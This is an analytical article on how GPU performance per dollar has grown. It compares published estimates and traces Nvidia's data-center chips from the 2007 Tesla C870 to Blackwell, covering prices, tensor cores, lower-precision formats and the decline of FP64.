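| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs | 2006–2021 | FP32 | Launch | 2.5 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 57 best in each month | 2006–2021 | FP32 | Launch | 3.0 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 used in machine learning | To 2021 | FP32 | Launch | 2.1 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 91 GPUs | To 2021 | FP16 | Launch | 2.3 |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | General GPUs | 2006–2021 | FP32 | Launch, constant dollars | 2.5 |
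| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 used in machine learning | 2010–2023 | FP32 | Launch or rental, constant dollars | 2.1 |
| Rahman, 2024 | Leading data-center GPUs | To 2024 | – | Share of server, constant dollars | 2.6 |
| Baily and colleagues, 2025 | GPUs of all classes | – | FP32 | – | 2.5–3.2 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | 68 Nvidia data-center GPUs | 2007–2025 | FP32 and TF32 | Launch, current dollars | 2.5 |
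| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | 68 Nvidia data-center GPUs | 2007–2025 | FP16 | Launch, current dollars | 2.0 |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2026 | Data-center GPUs | 2016–2024 | FP16 | – | 1.9 |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2026 | Data-center GPUs | 2016–2024 | Lowest precision | – | 1.3 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 chips, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | Speed × bits | Mostly one price per chip, 2025 dollars | 1.7 |

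### Four choices behind the spread

Estimates also differ in whether they hold the number format fixed or use the lowest available precision. Zheng and colleagues show the effect of this choice most clearly, because only the format differs between their two fits. FLOP/s per dollar grows 43% a year in FP16 and 69% a year at the lowest available precision. Over eight years, these rates multiply it by about 17 and 67, respectively. The higher figure is relevant only to users whose models still work well at the lower precision.

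Estimates differ partly because they cover different chips. In the 2023 study, FLOP/s per dollar doubled in 2.1 years for machine learning chips and 2.5 years for GPUs in general, but the estimates were too uncertain to establish a real difference. The choice of chips matters more when it determines whether tensor cores are counted. Much of the added capacity in data-center GPUs has come from tensor cores, so a sample of these GPUs shows fast growth in FP16 performance, while a broad sample measured on ordinary cores does not.

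Estimates also depend on whether they track average or best chips. In Epoch AI's 2022 study, the best-value chips improved more slowly per dollar than the full sample. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, the fastest chips also improved more slowly than the full sample. Weighting by spending gives another result. By the end of 2025, the spending-weighted average was about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar, compared with 3.6 × 10^12 for Google's TPU v6e. The average could therefore more than double without any new chip if all buyers could switch to the TPU at Google's cost.

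The choice between current and constant dollars matters least. Epoch AI's sales-based series shows improvement of 45% a year in current dollars and 49% in constant dollars. Constant dollars make even an unchanged chip appear to improve if its price doesn't rise with inflation. During 2023, the FLOP/s per dollar of Nvidia's A100 rose about 3% in the series, although neither its speed nor its assumed price had changed. Inflation averaged about 2.5% a year from 2007 to 2025, so the FP16 rate of Del Sozzo and colleagues would be about 44% in constant dollars, instead of 41%.

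Recent estimates for data-center chips nearly agree when they are calculated in similar ways. Del Sozzo and colleagues' FP16 rate is 44% a year after inflation, Zheng and colleagues' is 43%, and Epoch AI's sales-based rate is about 40% without the GB300's extra FP4 speed. All three imply a doubling about every two years. They cover different periods and are not fully independent, since all three use price data from Epoch AI.

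### Whether progress has sped up or slowed down

In Epoch AI's sales-based series, FLOP/s per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation in the data. Because the series includes only one major change of generation, it cannot show whether this apparent acceleration reflects such changes becoming larger or more frequent. The average growth rate also depends on the method. FLOP/s per dollar was 2.5 times as high in the last quarter as in the first, which is growth of about 40% a year. The fitted line gives 49% because it uses every quarter, including the long flat stretch before the jump.

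Performance per dollar rose 37-fold in the nine years from the P100 to the GB300. That is 49% a year, the same as the rate since 2023, so this longer comparison shows no acceleration.

There is some evidence of a slowdown at fixed precision. Zheng and colleagues give a price per TFLOP/s in FP16 of $92 for the V100 of 2017 and $16 for the B200 of 2024, which means speed per dollar grew 28% a year, or 26% with the $18 they give for the B200 elsewhere. Their fitted rate of 43% is much higher, probably because their data also includes the P100, which had no tensor cores. If so, much of the growth in FP16 speed per dollar came from the addition of tensor cores. However, a comparison of two chips depends heavily on their prices, and the B200's price is especially uncertain.

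The machine learning samples are too small for standard statistical tests to detect anything but a large change in the growth rate. Splitting the 2023 study's 33 priced chips into an earlier and a later half would make each half's growth rate about 2.8 times as uncertain as the full sample's, because each half would have half the chips and half the time span. Growth would have to rise from about 10% to about 75% a year for the difference to be significant at the 95% level. By the same calculation, a test on Epoch AI's 470 GPUs could detect a rise from about 26% to 40% a year, but those data end in 2021 and their FP32 speeds exclude tensor cores.

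## Nvidia's data-center chips from Tesla to Blackwell

Nvidia's B200, which went on sale in late 2024, does 16-bit arithmetic about 6,500 times as fast as the 2007 Tesla C870 did 32-bit arithmetic (FP32), the C870's fastest format. The B200 costs about 15 times as much in constant dollars, so speed per dollar rose roughly 425-fold, doubling every two years. Most of that gain came from the tensor cores. FP32 speed per dollar on the ordinary cores rose only about 14-fold, doubling every 4.5 years.

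The table follows Nvidia's main data-center chips up to Blackwell, which Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) still described in November 2026 as the latest generation. Prices are not adjusted for inflation, but the last two columns use 2024 dollars, as Our World in Data does, converted here with annual averages of the US consumer price index. One dollar in 2007 equals about $1.51 in 2024. The FP32 speeds exclude tensor cores, and the 16-bit speeds are for dense operations. A dash means the chip had no 16-bit arithmetic faster than its FP32.

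| Chip | On sale | Price | Kind of price | FP32, TFLOP/s | 16-bit, TFLOP/s | FP32, GFLOP/s per dollar | 16-bit, GFLOP/s per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C870 | June 2007 | $1,499 | Official | 0.35–0.52 | – | 0.15–0.23 | – |
| C1060 | 2008 | $1,699 | Official | 0.62–0.93 | – | 0.25–0.38 | – |
| C2050 | 2010 | $2,499 | Official | 1.0 | – | 0.29 | – |
| K20 | November 2012 | $3,199 | Press report of list price | 3.5 | – | 0.81 | – |
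| K20X | November 2012 | $3,799 | Press, approximate | 3.95 | – | 0.76 | – |
| K40 | November 2013 | $5,499 | Press, doubtful | 4.3 | – | 0.58 | – |
| K80 | November 2014 | $5,000 | Press | 8.7 | – | 1.3 | – |
| P100 | June 2016 | $5,699–7,374 | Hardware database, reseller | 9.3 | 18.7 | 0.96–1.2 | 1.9–2.5 |
| V100 | 2017 | $10,664–11,500 | Reseller, server maker | 15.7 | 125 | 1.1–1.2 | 8.5–9.2 |
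| A100 | June 2020 | $10,000–15,000 | Street prices | 19.5 | 312 | 1.1–1.6 | 17–26 |
| H100 | October 2022 | $27,000–35,000 | Analysts' estimates | 67 | 989 | 1.8–2.3 | 26–34 |
| B200 | Late 2024 | $30,000–40,000 | Executive's remark | 75 | 2,250 | 1.9–2.5 | 56–75 |
| GB300 | Mid-2025 | $38,000–49,000 | Analysts' estimates | About 80 | 2,500 | 1.7–2.2 | 52–68 |

The table gives a range of speeds for the first two chips because Nvidia's official figures include the extra multipliers described earlier. Nvidia (2008) rated the C1060 at 933 GFLOP/s, of which multiply-adds account for two-thirds. The calculations below use the lower figures because Nvidia rated its later chips on multiply-adds alone. The table lists the plug-in (PCIe) card version of the P100, but for the V100 through the B200 it lists the slightly faster modules that mount directly on a server's circuit board. The GB300 is the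 version of Nvidia's B300 GPU for systems that combine GPUs with Nvidia's own CPUs. The table omits the M40 of 2015 because no reliable launch price is available.

### 2007 to 2016

Growth in the number of transistors explains most of the increase in speed over the first nine years. The C870's chip had 681 million transistors on 484 square millimeters, according to the hardware database TechPowerUp. The P100's had 15.3 billion on 610 square millimeters, or 22 times as many transistors on a chip a quarter larger. FP32 speed rose 27-fold.

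FP32 speed per dollar rose by about 65% from the C870 to the C1060. The C1060 cost only $200 more and had almost twice as many processors, 240 instead of 128, though they ran at a slightly lower clock speed. Tom's Hardware's *Second-gen Tesla Packs More Memory, Bandwidth, Processing Horsepower* reported that heat had forced Nvidia to run the card more slowly than the rack-mounted version.

Fermi, the next generation, brought little improvement by this measure. Nvidia (2009) announced the C2050 at $2,499, almost 50% more than the C1060, with about 1 TFLOP/s in FP32. Much of the design effort went into features for scientific computing. FP64 became seven times as fast, according to Nvidia's *Tesla C2050 / C2070 GPU Computing Processor* (2010), and the cards gained error-correcting memory. FP32 speed per dollar rose 14% counting only multiply-adds, but fell by about a quarter using Nvidia's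 official peak speeds.

Nvidia also offered the C2070, which had the same processor as the C2050 but 6 GB of memory instead of 3 GB, for $3,999. Its FP32 speed per dollar was more than a third lower, but it was the better card for programs that needed the extra memory. Comparing later chips by speed per dollar has the same problem, because part of their price is for memory, which FLOP/s does not measure.

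Kepler followed in 2012 and brought the largest improvement of the period. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Launches Tesla K40* compares the K20X with the M2090, the fastest Fermi card. The number of transistors rose from 3 billion to 7.1 billion, and FP32 speed nearly tripled, from 1.33 to 3.95 TFLOP/s. Speed may have risen more than the transistor count partly because Kepler devoted less of the chip to FP64, which ran at a third of the FP32 rate instead of half. The cheaper K20 had nearly three times the FP32 speed per dollar of the C2050.

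The K40 was only 9% faster than the K20X but cost about 45% more, if AnandTech's price, which it printed with a question mark, is right. Nvidia had enabled all 15 of the chip's processor blocks, up from 14 in the K20X, and doubled the memory.

A year later the K80 put two chips on one card for $5,000. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Launches Tesla K80, GK210 GPU* puts it 74% ahead of the K40 in speed. The gap between the K80's 8.7 TFLOP/s and the K40's 4.3 TFLOP/s is larger because only the K80's figure includes the higher clock speed the card reaches temporarily when power and temperature allow. The 74% difference implies about 5 TFLOP/s for the K40 on the same basis. With its lower price, the K80 gave almost twice the K40's FP32 speed per dollar.

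The 2016 P100 offered slightly less FP32 performance per dollar than the K80. But it could perform FP16 operations at twice the FP32 rate, and it was Nvidia's first data-center GPU with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Nvidia rated this memory at 732 GB per second, compared with 76.8 GB per second for the C870's memory.

### 2016 to 2022

The V100 introduced tensor cores, which gave it 125 TFLOP/s on 16-bit matrices. That was eight times the speed of its ordinary cores in FP32 and six times the P100's best FP16 speed. Microway, a reseller, listed the P100 module at $9,428 and the V100 module at $10,664. It calculated that the price of one TFLOP/s for deep learning had dropped from $445 to $85. This was the largest gain per dollar of any step in the record.

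FP32 speed improved far less. The V100 had 43% more ordinary cores than the P100 on a chip about a third larger, and its FP32 speed was about 50% higher than that of the P100 module. In 2020 The Next Platform, a trade publication, found P100 modules selling for around $5,000 and V100 modules for around $7,500, so FP32 speed per dollar was almost identical.

The A100 was 2.5 times as fast as the V100 in 16-bit arithmetic and initially cost about the same. It had 54 billion transistors, compared with the V100's 21 billion, thanks to a newer manufacturing process. The Next Platform estimated a street price of around $10,000 at launch, less than the $11,500 that IBM had charged for a V100 in late 2017. At the geometric mean of the prices in the table, 16-bit speed per dollar rose 2.4-fold.

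The H100 was 3.2 times as fast as the A100 because it had 1.2 times as many tensor cores, each core did twice as much work per clock tick, and the clock ran about 1.3 times as fast. The H100 had 528 tensor cores, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Launches Hopper H100, World's Largest AI And Compute Accelerator*.

But the H100 cost about 2.5 times as much as the A100, so after inflation its 16-bit speed per dollar was only about 1.4 times as high. That estimate is very uncertain, since there was almost no gain if the A100 cost $10,000 and the H100 $35,000, but speed per dollar doubled if they cost $15,000 and $27,000.

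The Next Platform noted in 2022 that when a network switch chip doubles in capacity, its price typically rises only 1.3- to 1.5-fold, because large cloud companies insist on a falling cost per unit of capacity. If the H100 had followed this pattern, it would have cost 1.5 to 2 times as much as the A100.

Nvidia began selling the H200 in 2024 with the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB. Epoch AI estimates that the extra memory adds about $1,000 to the production cost and would add about $4,000 to the price at Nvidia's usual margin. At that price, the H200 would deliver about 12% fewer FLOP/s per dollar than the H100, though it could still be better value for work limited by memory.

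### Since 2022

The B200 contains two large dies, or pieces of silicon, in one package. Lockwood, who publishes reference notes on supercomputer hardware, lists its dense 16-bit speed as 2,250 TFLOP/s for the standard server version. That is 2.3 times the H100's speed, so each die is only 14% faster than the H100's single die. Nvidia seems to have charged only about 5% more for the B200 in constant dollars, based on the midpoints of the two chips' price ranges, so 16-bit speed per dollar rose 2.2-fold.

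Most buyers get the B200 as part of the GB200, which combines two B200s with a CPU. Epoch AI estimates the GB200's price at $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU. At 2,500 TFLOP/s per GPU, it provides 60 to 76 GFLOP/s per dollar, about the same as the standalone B200.

The GB300 has more memory and faster FP4 arithmetic than the GB200, but the same 16-bit speed. Since Epoch AI estimates that it costs 10% to 20% more, its 16-bit speed per dollar is roughly 14% lower. In Epoch AI's sales-based series, the GB300 leads the GB200 by about a third because of its FP4 speed.

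### Growth by period

The doubling times below compare only the first and last chip of each period. For FP32 from 2007 to 2016, the calculation runs as follows:

- The C870 cost $1,499, or $2,268 in 2024 dollars. Its 346 GFLOP/s gives 0.153 GFLOP/s per dollar.
- The geometric mean of the P100's two prices is $6,483, or $8,473 in 2024 dollars. Its 9,300 GFLOP/s gives 1.10 GFLOP/s per dollar.
- The ratio is 1.10 / 0.153 = 7.2, which is ln 7.2 / ln 2 = 2.85 doublings.
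- Nine years divided by 2.85 gives a doubling time of 3.2 years.

The next table applies the same method to the later periods and to speed alone. The C870 had no faster 16-bit arithmetic, so the 16-bit columns also start from its FP32 speed. All doubling times are in years.

| Period | FP32 speed | FP32 speed per dollar | 16-bit speed | 16-bit speed per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2016 (C870 to P100) | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
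| 2016–2022 (P100 to H100) | 2.2 | 7.1 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 2022–2024 (H100 to B200) | 13 | More than 20 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

Starting from the official 518 GFLOP/s for the C870 would lengthen the first FP32 doubling time per dollar from 3.2 to 4.0 years.

In the first two periods, speed grew much faster than speed per dollar because prices also rose. From the P100 to the H100, FP32 speed increased sevenfold, but the price in constant dollars nearly quadrupled, so speed per dollar less than doubled. In 16-bit arithmetic, speed rose 53-fold and speed per dollar about 14-fold. In the last period, the price barely changed, so speed per dollar grew about as fast as speed.

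The table also shows that FP32 speed per dollar nearly stopped improving. Over the whole period it grew 16% a year, about half the rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues found when they included TF32.

The rapid 16-bit growth from 2016 to 2022 came mostly from the step from the P100 to the V100. At the midpoints of the price ranges, speed per dollar rose 4-fold in that step, 2.4-fold from the V100 to the A100 and 1.4-fold from the A100 to the H100. Growth has been slower since tensor cores arrived with the V100. From the V100 to the B200, 16-bit speed per dollar grew 7.4-fold in about seven years, or 33% a year, doubling every 2.4 years. Epoch AI's November 2026 overview gives a similar doubling time of about 2.5 years for chips since the early 2010s.

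### Why official prices became scarce

The prices of early Tesla cards were public. Besides the C870, Engadget's *NVIDIA launches Tesla* (2007) listed a desktop unit with two GPUs at $7,500 and a rack-mounted server at $12,000.

Nvidia had not published prices for the K20 and K20X when The Register guessed, in *Nvidia launches not one but two Kepler2 GPU coprocessors* (2012), that the K20 would sell for $3,000 to $3,500 and the K20X for $500 to $1,000 more. CDRinfo reported a list price of $3,199 for the K20, and AnandTech later gave about $3,799 for the K20X, both within the guessed ranges. Nvidia sold the K20 through ordinary retail channels, but the K20X only through server makers, which had to provide the cooling.

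Starting with the P100 in 2016, Nvidia's fastest data-center chips came as modules with their own connector. The system builder Exxact (2016) described this form as necessary to make the best use of Nvidia's fast links between GPUs. Buyers of a server full of these modules usually see one price for the whole machine.

The Next Platform criticized Nvidia in 2022 for not publishing suggested prices for its data-center GPUs. Without list prices, resellers have no agreed starting point for discounts, and customers cannot tell how much extra they pay when chips are scarce. Epoch AI suggests that the last flagship AI product with an official price may have been the DGX A100, an eight-GPU server that Nvidia launched in 2020 at $199,000. That is about $25,000 per GPU, 2.5 times what The Next Platform estimated for the A100 module alone.

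Researchers now rely on three substitutes, each with its own weaknesses.

**Reseller listings** give actual prices, but usually for single units. TechPowerUp gives a launch price of $5,699 for the 16 GB P100, while Microway's *NVIDIA Tesla P100 Price Analysis* listed the same version at $7,374, 29% more. The first public price for the H100 came from a Japanese retailer, which was taking orders for the plug-in card at about $33,000 before tax, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Hopper H100 80GB Price Revealed*. The Next Platform thought this "crazy high" and, based on earlier generations, expected about $17,500 for the card and $19,500 for the faster module. Later estimates for the module were mostly much higher. If The Next Platform had been right, the H100's speed per dollar would have been 2.25 times the A100's instead of 1.4 times.

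**Executives' remarks** are authoritative but imprecise. Jensen Huang said in March 2024 that a Blackwell GPU would cost $30,000 to $40,000, then clarified that prices would vary because Nvidia would not sell just the chip. In late 2025 he said that Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper-generation GPUs (the H100 and H200) outside China for $100 billion, which is $25,000 each. Epoch AI instead estimates Hopper revenue from Nvidia's financial reports at about $126 billion, or around $30,000 per GPU. Rounding in Huang's figures and revenue from servers and other products could each explain some of the difference.

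Analysts' estimates often differ in what the price includes. In May 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis put the GPUs in an H100 server at about $24,000 each, but the complete server at $34,000 per GPU. In March 2024 CNBC reported a range of $25,000 to $40,000 from analysts without distinguishing GPUs from servers. Epoch AI gave a range of $27,000 to $35,000 for 2022 and 2023. It also calculated a price for the B200 from an estimated production cost of about $6,400. At gross margins of 75% to 80%, this implies a price of $25,000 to $32,000, mostly below Huang's range.

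### How much a price error matters

Price errors distort estimated growth rates more over shorter periods. At the midpoints of the price ranges, 16-bit speed per dollar rose 2.2-fold from the H100 to the B200, a doubling time of 1.9 years. If the H100 cost $27,000 and the B200 $40,000, the gain was 1.6-fold and the doubling time 2.9 years. If they cost $35,000 and $30,000, the gain was 2.8-fold and the doubling time 1.4 years. The estimated rate of progress since 2022 therefore varies about twofold depending on the prices used.

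An error in the B200's price has less effect on the estimated doubling time over longer periods. If the true price were 25% higher than the midpoint, the B200's speed per dollar would be 0.32 doublings lower. The B200 gained only 1.1 doublings over the H100, so the doubling time between those two chips would rise from 1.9 to about 2.7 years. The gain since the C870 is 8.7 doublings, so the doubling time over that period would rise only from 2.0 to 2.1 years.

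The GB200's improvement over the H100 also depends on which year's H100 price is used. In Epoch AI's sales-based series, the GB200 offers about 2.1 times the H100's performance per dollar at the H100's 2023 price, which reflects progress between launches. At the H100's lower 2025 price, which reflects the choice buyers faced that year, the ratio is only 1.76. The series' performance ratio for these two chips is the same as the ratio of their 16-bit speeds.

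Asking prices for complete servers suggest an even smaller advantage for Blackwell. Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* reported median asking prices per GPU in 2026 of $68,035 for new B300 servers and $40,555 for new H100 servers, both in standard eight-GPU configurations. At those prices, the B300 provided only about 36% more 16-bit speed per dollar than the H100. Large buyers may pay different prices.

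Comparing speeds in different number formats can cause even larger errors. Epoch AI's November 2026 overview lists the P100 at $5,700 and the H100 at $34,000, and reports that the H100 provides 17 times as much computation per dollar. At six times the price, the H100 would need to be about 100 times as fast, about twice the actual increase in 16-bit arithmetic. That ratio roughly matches the H100's FP8 speed divided by the P100's FP16 speed. Using 16-bit speeds for both chips reduces the gain in computation per dollar to about 9-fold. With the same 16-bit speeds but the table's price midpoints in constant dollars, the gain is about 14-fold.

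## How much of the gain comes from lower-precision arithmetic

Most of the speedup in Nvidia's data-center chips between 2016 and 2024 came from tensor cores and lower precision. The B200's FP4 speed is about 970 times the P100's FP32 speed. Faster ordinary cores account for a factor of 8, while tensor cores and lower precision account for the remaining factor of 120. Prices roughly quadrupled in constant dollars, so a dollar bought about 240 times as many operations per second for buyers who could use FP4, but only twice as many for those who needed FP32.

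### A separate trend for each format

Nvidia added number formats to its tensor cores one at a time, so the data for each format start at a different date. The growth rates below use constant dollars and the midpoints of the price ranges for Nvidia's main chips.

| Format | First data-center chip with tensor core support | Chips compared | Gain in speed per dollar | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
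| FP64 | A100 (2020) | C2050 to H100, 2010–2022 | 14-fold | 24% |
| FP32 | None | C870 to B200, 2007–2024 | 14-fold | 16% |
| TF32 (19 bits) | A100 (2020) | A100 to B200, 2020–2024 | 3.1-fold | 28% |
| 16-bit | V100 (2017) | V100 to B200, 2017–2024 | 7.4-fold | 33% |
| FP8 | H100 (2022) | H100 to B200, 2022–2024 | 2.2-fold | 44% |
| FP4 | B200 (2024) | B200 to GB300, 2024–2025 | 1.4-fold | Period too short |

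FP8 and 16-bit speed per dollar both grew 44% a year between the H100 and the B200, because both chips run FP8 at exactly twice the 16-bit speed. TF32 ran at half the 16-bit speed from the A100 to the B200. The three formats therefore followed the same trend, and their growth rates differ in the table only because their data start in different years. FP32 on ordinary cores and FP64 followed separate trends.

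Separating number formats is harder in data that covers many manufacturers. Epoch AI counts tensor cores separately from its 36% trend in 16-bit speed. But its 16-bit series for ordinary cores lists the H100 at 130 TFLOP/s, its speed without tensor cores, and the B200 at 2,200 TFLOP/s, its speed with them. The 36% may therefore include some of the gain from switching to tensor cores.

### Why fewer bits give more speed

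A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent that sets its size, and significant bits. To multiply two numbers, a circuit multiplies every significant bit of one by every significant bit of the other. FP32 has 24 significant bits, so a multiplication takes 24 × 24 = 576 one-bit products. FP16 has 11, which reduces the total to 121, so an FP16 multiplier needs only about a fifth as much circuitry.

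Lower precision usually doubles speed rather than raising it fivefold, because the chip also has to deliver the numbers, add up the products and store the results. The simplest way to double speed is to run two FP16 operations at once in each FP32 core. The P100 could do this under the right circumstances, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces Tesla P100 Accelerator*.

Shorter numbers also take less time to move and less room to store. According to Nvidia, its B300 can transfer 8 TB per second to and from memory, which is 4 trillion 16-bit numbers or 16 trillion 4-bit numbers. A model with 300 billion weights takes up 600 GB in a 16-bit format and about 150 GB in a 4-bit one. The B300 has 288 GB of memory, so only the 4-bit version fits on one chip.

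Tensor cores save work differently, by reusing the numbers they fetch. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. An ordinary core fetches two numbers for each multiplication, or 128 in total, while a tensor core fetches the matrices' 32 numbers once and uses each four times. Each tensor core instruction also starts many operations, so the chip has fewer instructions to read and schedule. The first tensor cores limited the loss of precision by multiplying FP16 numbers but adding the products in FP32. Epoch AI's 2023 study lists other savings in later chips, including data compression and the removal of unneeded buffers.

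That study also found that, on average, machine learning chips were about 5 times as fast with TF32 as with FP32, 8 times as fast with 16-bit arithmetic on matrix units, 13 times with 8-bit integers and 18 times with 4-bit integers. At the study's FP32 growth rate, an eightfold gain would have taken about seven years. The H100 was 7 times as fast with TF32 as with FP32, 15 times with 16-bit arithmetic and 30 times with 8-bit integers.

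These ratios depend on how a designer divides up the chip as well as on the number of bits. According to the specifications of Nvidia's eight-GPU HGX boards, FP4 is four times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic on the B200, as expected if speed doubles each time the number of bits halves. But it is six times as fast on the B300 and almost nine times as fast on Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Rubin's FP8 is 4.4 times as fast as its 16-bit arithmetic, although FP8 numbers are half as long. The Rubin figures are preliminary.

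Lower-precision arithmetic can be slower than higher-precision arithmetic. Nvidia's B300 performs 8-bit integer operations much more slowly than 16-bit floating-point operations, and at one twenty-fourth of the B200's 8-bit integer rate. Nvidia evidently removed most of the circuits for 8-bit integer operations.

### The gain from the P100 to the B200

The next table splits the gain into three steps. The first compares the two chips' ordinary FP32 cores. The second compares the B200's ordinary cores with its tensor cores at 16-bit precision, and the third compares those tensor cores at 16-bit and 4-bit precision.

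| Step | From | To | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 on ordinary cores, P100 to B200 | 9.3 TFLOP/s | 75 TFLOP/s | 8.1 | 3.0 |
| FP32 on ordinary cores to 16-bit on tensor cores | 75 TFLOP/s | 2,250 TFLOP/s | 30 | 4.9 |
| 16-bit to FP8 and then FP4 | 2,250 TFLOP/s | 9,000 TFLOP/s | 4 | 2.0 |
| Total speed | 9.3 TFLOP/s | 9,000 TFLOP/s | 968 | 9.9 |
| Price in 2024 dollars | $8,473 | $34,641 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
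| Speed per dollar | 1.1 GFLOP/s | 260 GFLOP/s | 237 | 7.9 |

The price rise cancels a gain as large as the one from switching from 16-bit arithmetic to FP4. Used only for 16-bit work, a B200 delivers 242 times the P100's FP32 speed at four times the price, a 59-fold gain per dollar. The 237-fold gain becomes 273-fold if the B200 costs $30,000, the low end of its price range, and 205-fold if it costs $40,000, the high end.

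How much of this gain comes from lower precision depends on how one divides the factor of 30. On the B200, moving from ordinary cores to TF32 tensor cores, which reach 1,125 TFLOP/s, gives a factor of 15, and moving from TF32 to 16-bit formats gives a factor of 2. FP8 and FP4 together add a factor of 4, so using fewer bits on the tensor cores provides at least an eightfold gain, or 3 of the 9.9 doublings.

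The factor of 15 also includes some loss of precision. TF32 covers the same range as FP32 but keeps only 11 significant bits, like FP16. A tensor core that multiplied full FP32 numbers would need far larger multipliers, so fewer of them would fit on the chip. Attributing the whole factor of 15 to lower precision would make its contribution 120-fold, or 6.9 doublings. The factor of 16 that Bill Dally credited to number formats is closer to the low end.

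The split describes the chips Nvidia built. FP32 might have improved faster if tensor cores had not taken up part of each chip, so the factor of 8 for ordinary cores probably understates what better manufacturing and larger chips could have done for FP32, and the factor of 30 overstates what buyers gained by giving up precision.

### Why the trend in the best format is steeper

A line through the fastest format available at each date rises more steeply than a line for any one format, because it adds the gains from new formats to the gains within each. If P₁₆ is a chip's 16-bit speed per dollar and r is the ratio of its fastest speed to its 16-bit speed, then

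ln P(best) = ln P₁₆ + ln r

A chip's speed per dollar in its fastest format is its 16-bit speed per dollar multiplied by r, the ratio of its speed in that format to its 16-bit speed. This ratio was 1 for the P100, whose fastest format was FP16, 2 for the H100 and 4 for the B200. Over the eight and a half years from the P100 to the B200, 16-bit speed per dollar grew 49% a year and r grew 18% a year. Speed per dollar in the fastest format therefore grew about 75% a year (1.49 × 1.18 ≈ 1.75), doubling every 1.2 years, compared with every 1.7 years for 16-bit speed per dollar.

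The 49% itself includes the one-time gain from tensor cores. Starting from the V100 leaves that gain out and lowers the rate to 33%.

| P100 or V100 to B200 | Growth per year | Gain if it continued for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Best format, from the P100 | 75% | 270-fold |
| 16-bit, from the P100 | 49% | 54-fold |
| 16-bit, from the V100 | 33% | 17-fold |

Further gains from lower precision would require using fewer bits per number, and only two halvings remain below 4 bits. An FP4 number has at most 16 possible values, a 2-bit number has four and a 1-bit number has two. If each halving doubled speed, going from 4 bits to 1 would only quadruple it.

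Nvidia can also raise r without removing bits, by giving more of the chip to its lowest-precision format. Rubin's FP4 speed is 3.9 times the B200's, while its 16-bit speed is only 1.8 times as high. This approach can sustain the best-format trend for another generation or so, but it slows progress in the other formats and stops working once little of the chip is left for them. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends since 2007 will continue at the same rates, partly because they expect diminishing returns from lower precision and from joining several dies.

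### The decline of FP64

FP64 keeps about 16 decimal digits. Scientists use it in simulations where small rounding errors could build up over many steps. It was a selling point of Nvidia's early data-center chips, and Nvidia still advertised 60 TFLOP/s of FP64 for scientific computing on the H100. The final figure was 67 TFLOP/s, according to the University of Tübingen's *H100*, a guide for users of its computing cluster.

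The B200 is slower in FP64 than the H100, and the B300 has almost no FP64 capacity. The table gives each chip's fastest FP64 speed, using tensor cores where they support FP64, and that speed per 2024 dollar.

| Chip | On sale | FP64, TFLOP/s | 16-bit speed as a multiple of FP64 | FP64, GFLOP/s per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2050 | 2010 | 0.5 | – | 0.14 |
| P100 | 2016 | 4.7 | 4 | 0.55 |
| A100 | 2020 | 19.5 | 16 | 1.3 |
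| H100 | 2022 | 67 | 15 | 2.0 |
| B200 | 2024 | 37 | 61 | 1.1 |
| GB300 | 2025 | About 1.2 | About 2,000 | 0.03 |

FP64 speed per dollar peaked with the H100. The B200 offers about half as much as the H100, and the GB300 offers about a fifth as much as the C2050 did in 2010.

Del Sozzo and colleagues nevertheless found that FP64 speed grew 40% a year among chips with more than eight FP64 cores in each processor block. The B300 has fewer, so the steep drop from the B200 to the B300 does not lower that trend. The B300 belongs to their second group, which otherwise consists mostly of chips related to Nvidia's gaming and workstation designs. In that group, FP64 speed grew 20% a year, but speed per dollar grew only 5%, doubling every 14 years.

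Del Sozzo and colleagues think Nvidia reused the transistors for lower-precision formats because AI does not need FP64. They add that some scientific fields may not need it either, citing a 2019 paper in which Domke and colleagues asked whether supercomputers had more FP64 hardware than they could use. Exxact, which sells systems for scientific computing, recommends the B200 to customers who need FP64 and the B300 to those who want more memory and FP4 speed. AMD's fastest 2025 GPU has 63 times the B300's FP64 speed, so the decline in FP64 speed on Nvidia's GPUs reflects the company's priorities rather than a technical limit.

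Rubin reverses part of the decline. Nvidia lists it at 33 TFLOP/s in FP64, about the speed of the H100 without tensor cores, and at 200 TFLOP/s for FP64 matrix multiplication by emulation. Emulation splits each long number into several shorter ones, multiplies the pieces on tensor cores and adds the results. To match the H100's FP64 speed per dollar, Rubin would have to cost no more than about $16,000 in 2024 dollars without emulation, or $98,000 with it. The chip's value to scientists therefore depends largely on whether their programs consist mainly of matrix multiplication and can use emulation.

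### Whether an FP4 operation should count like an FP16 one

Analysts count low-precision operations in different ways. Under Huang's law, an FP4 operation counts the same as an FP16 one. Del Sozzo and colleagues compare chips only within a format. In Epoch AI's sales-based series, an FP4 operation counts for a quarter of an FP16 one because it has a quarter of the bits. This weighting comes from US export controls, which use whichever format gives a chip the highest score.

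Bit weighting is convenient for regulators because a maker cannot change a chip's score much just by quoting its performance in a different number format. But it treats an operation on half as many bits as worth exactly half as much, and that ratio doesn't follow from anything about neural networks.

The argument for counting all operations equally is that a neural network performs the same number of multiplications in every format. If its answers are equally good in FP4, a chip that multiplies four times as fast in that format can produce up to four times as many answers. Epoch AI argued in a 2023 study that low precision was sufficient for both developing and running models. It described a cycle in which researchers try a format, chipmakers build circuits for it, and the faster circuits lead more researchers to use it. Epoch AI also notes in its hardware database that AI developers have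 been moving to lower-precision formats.

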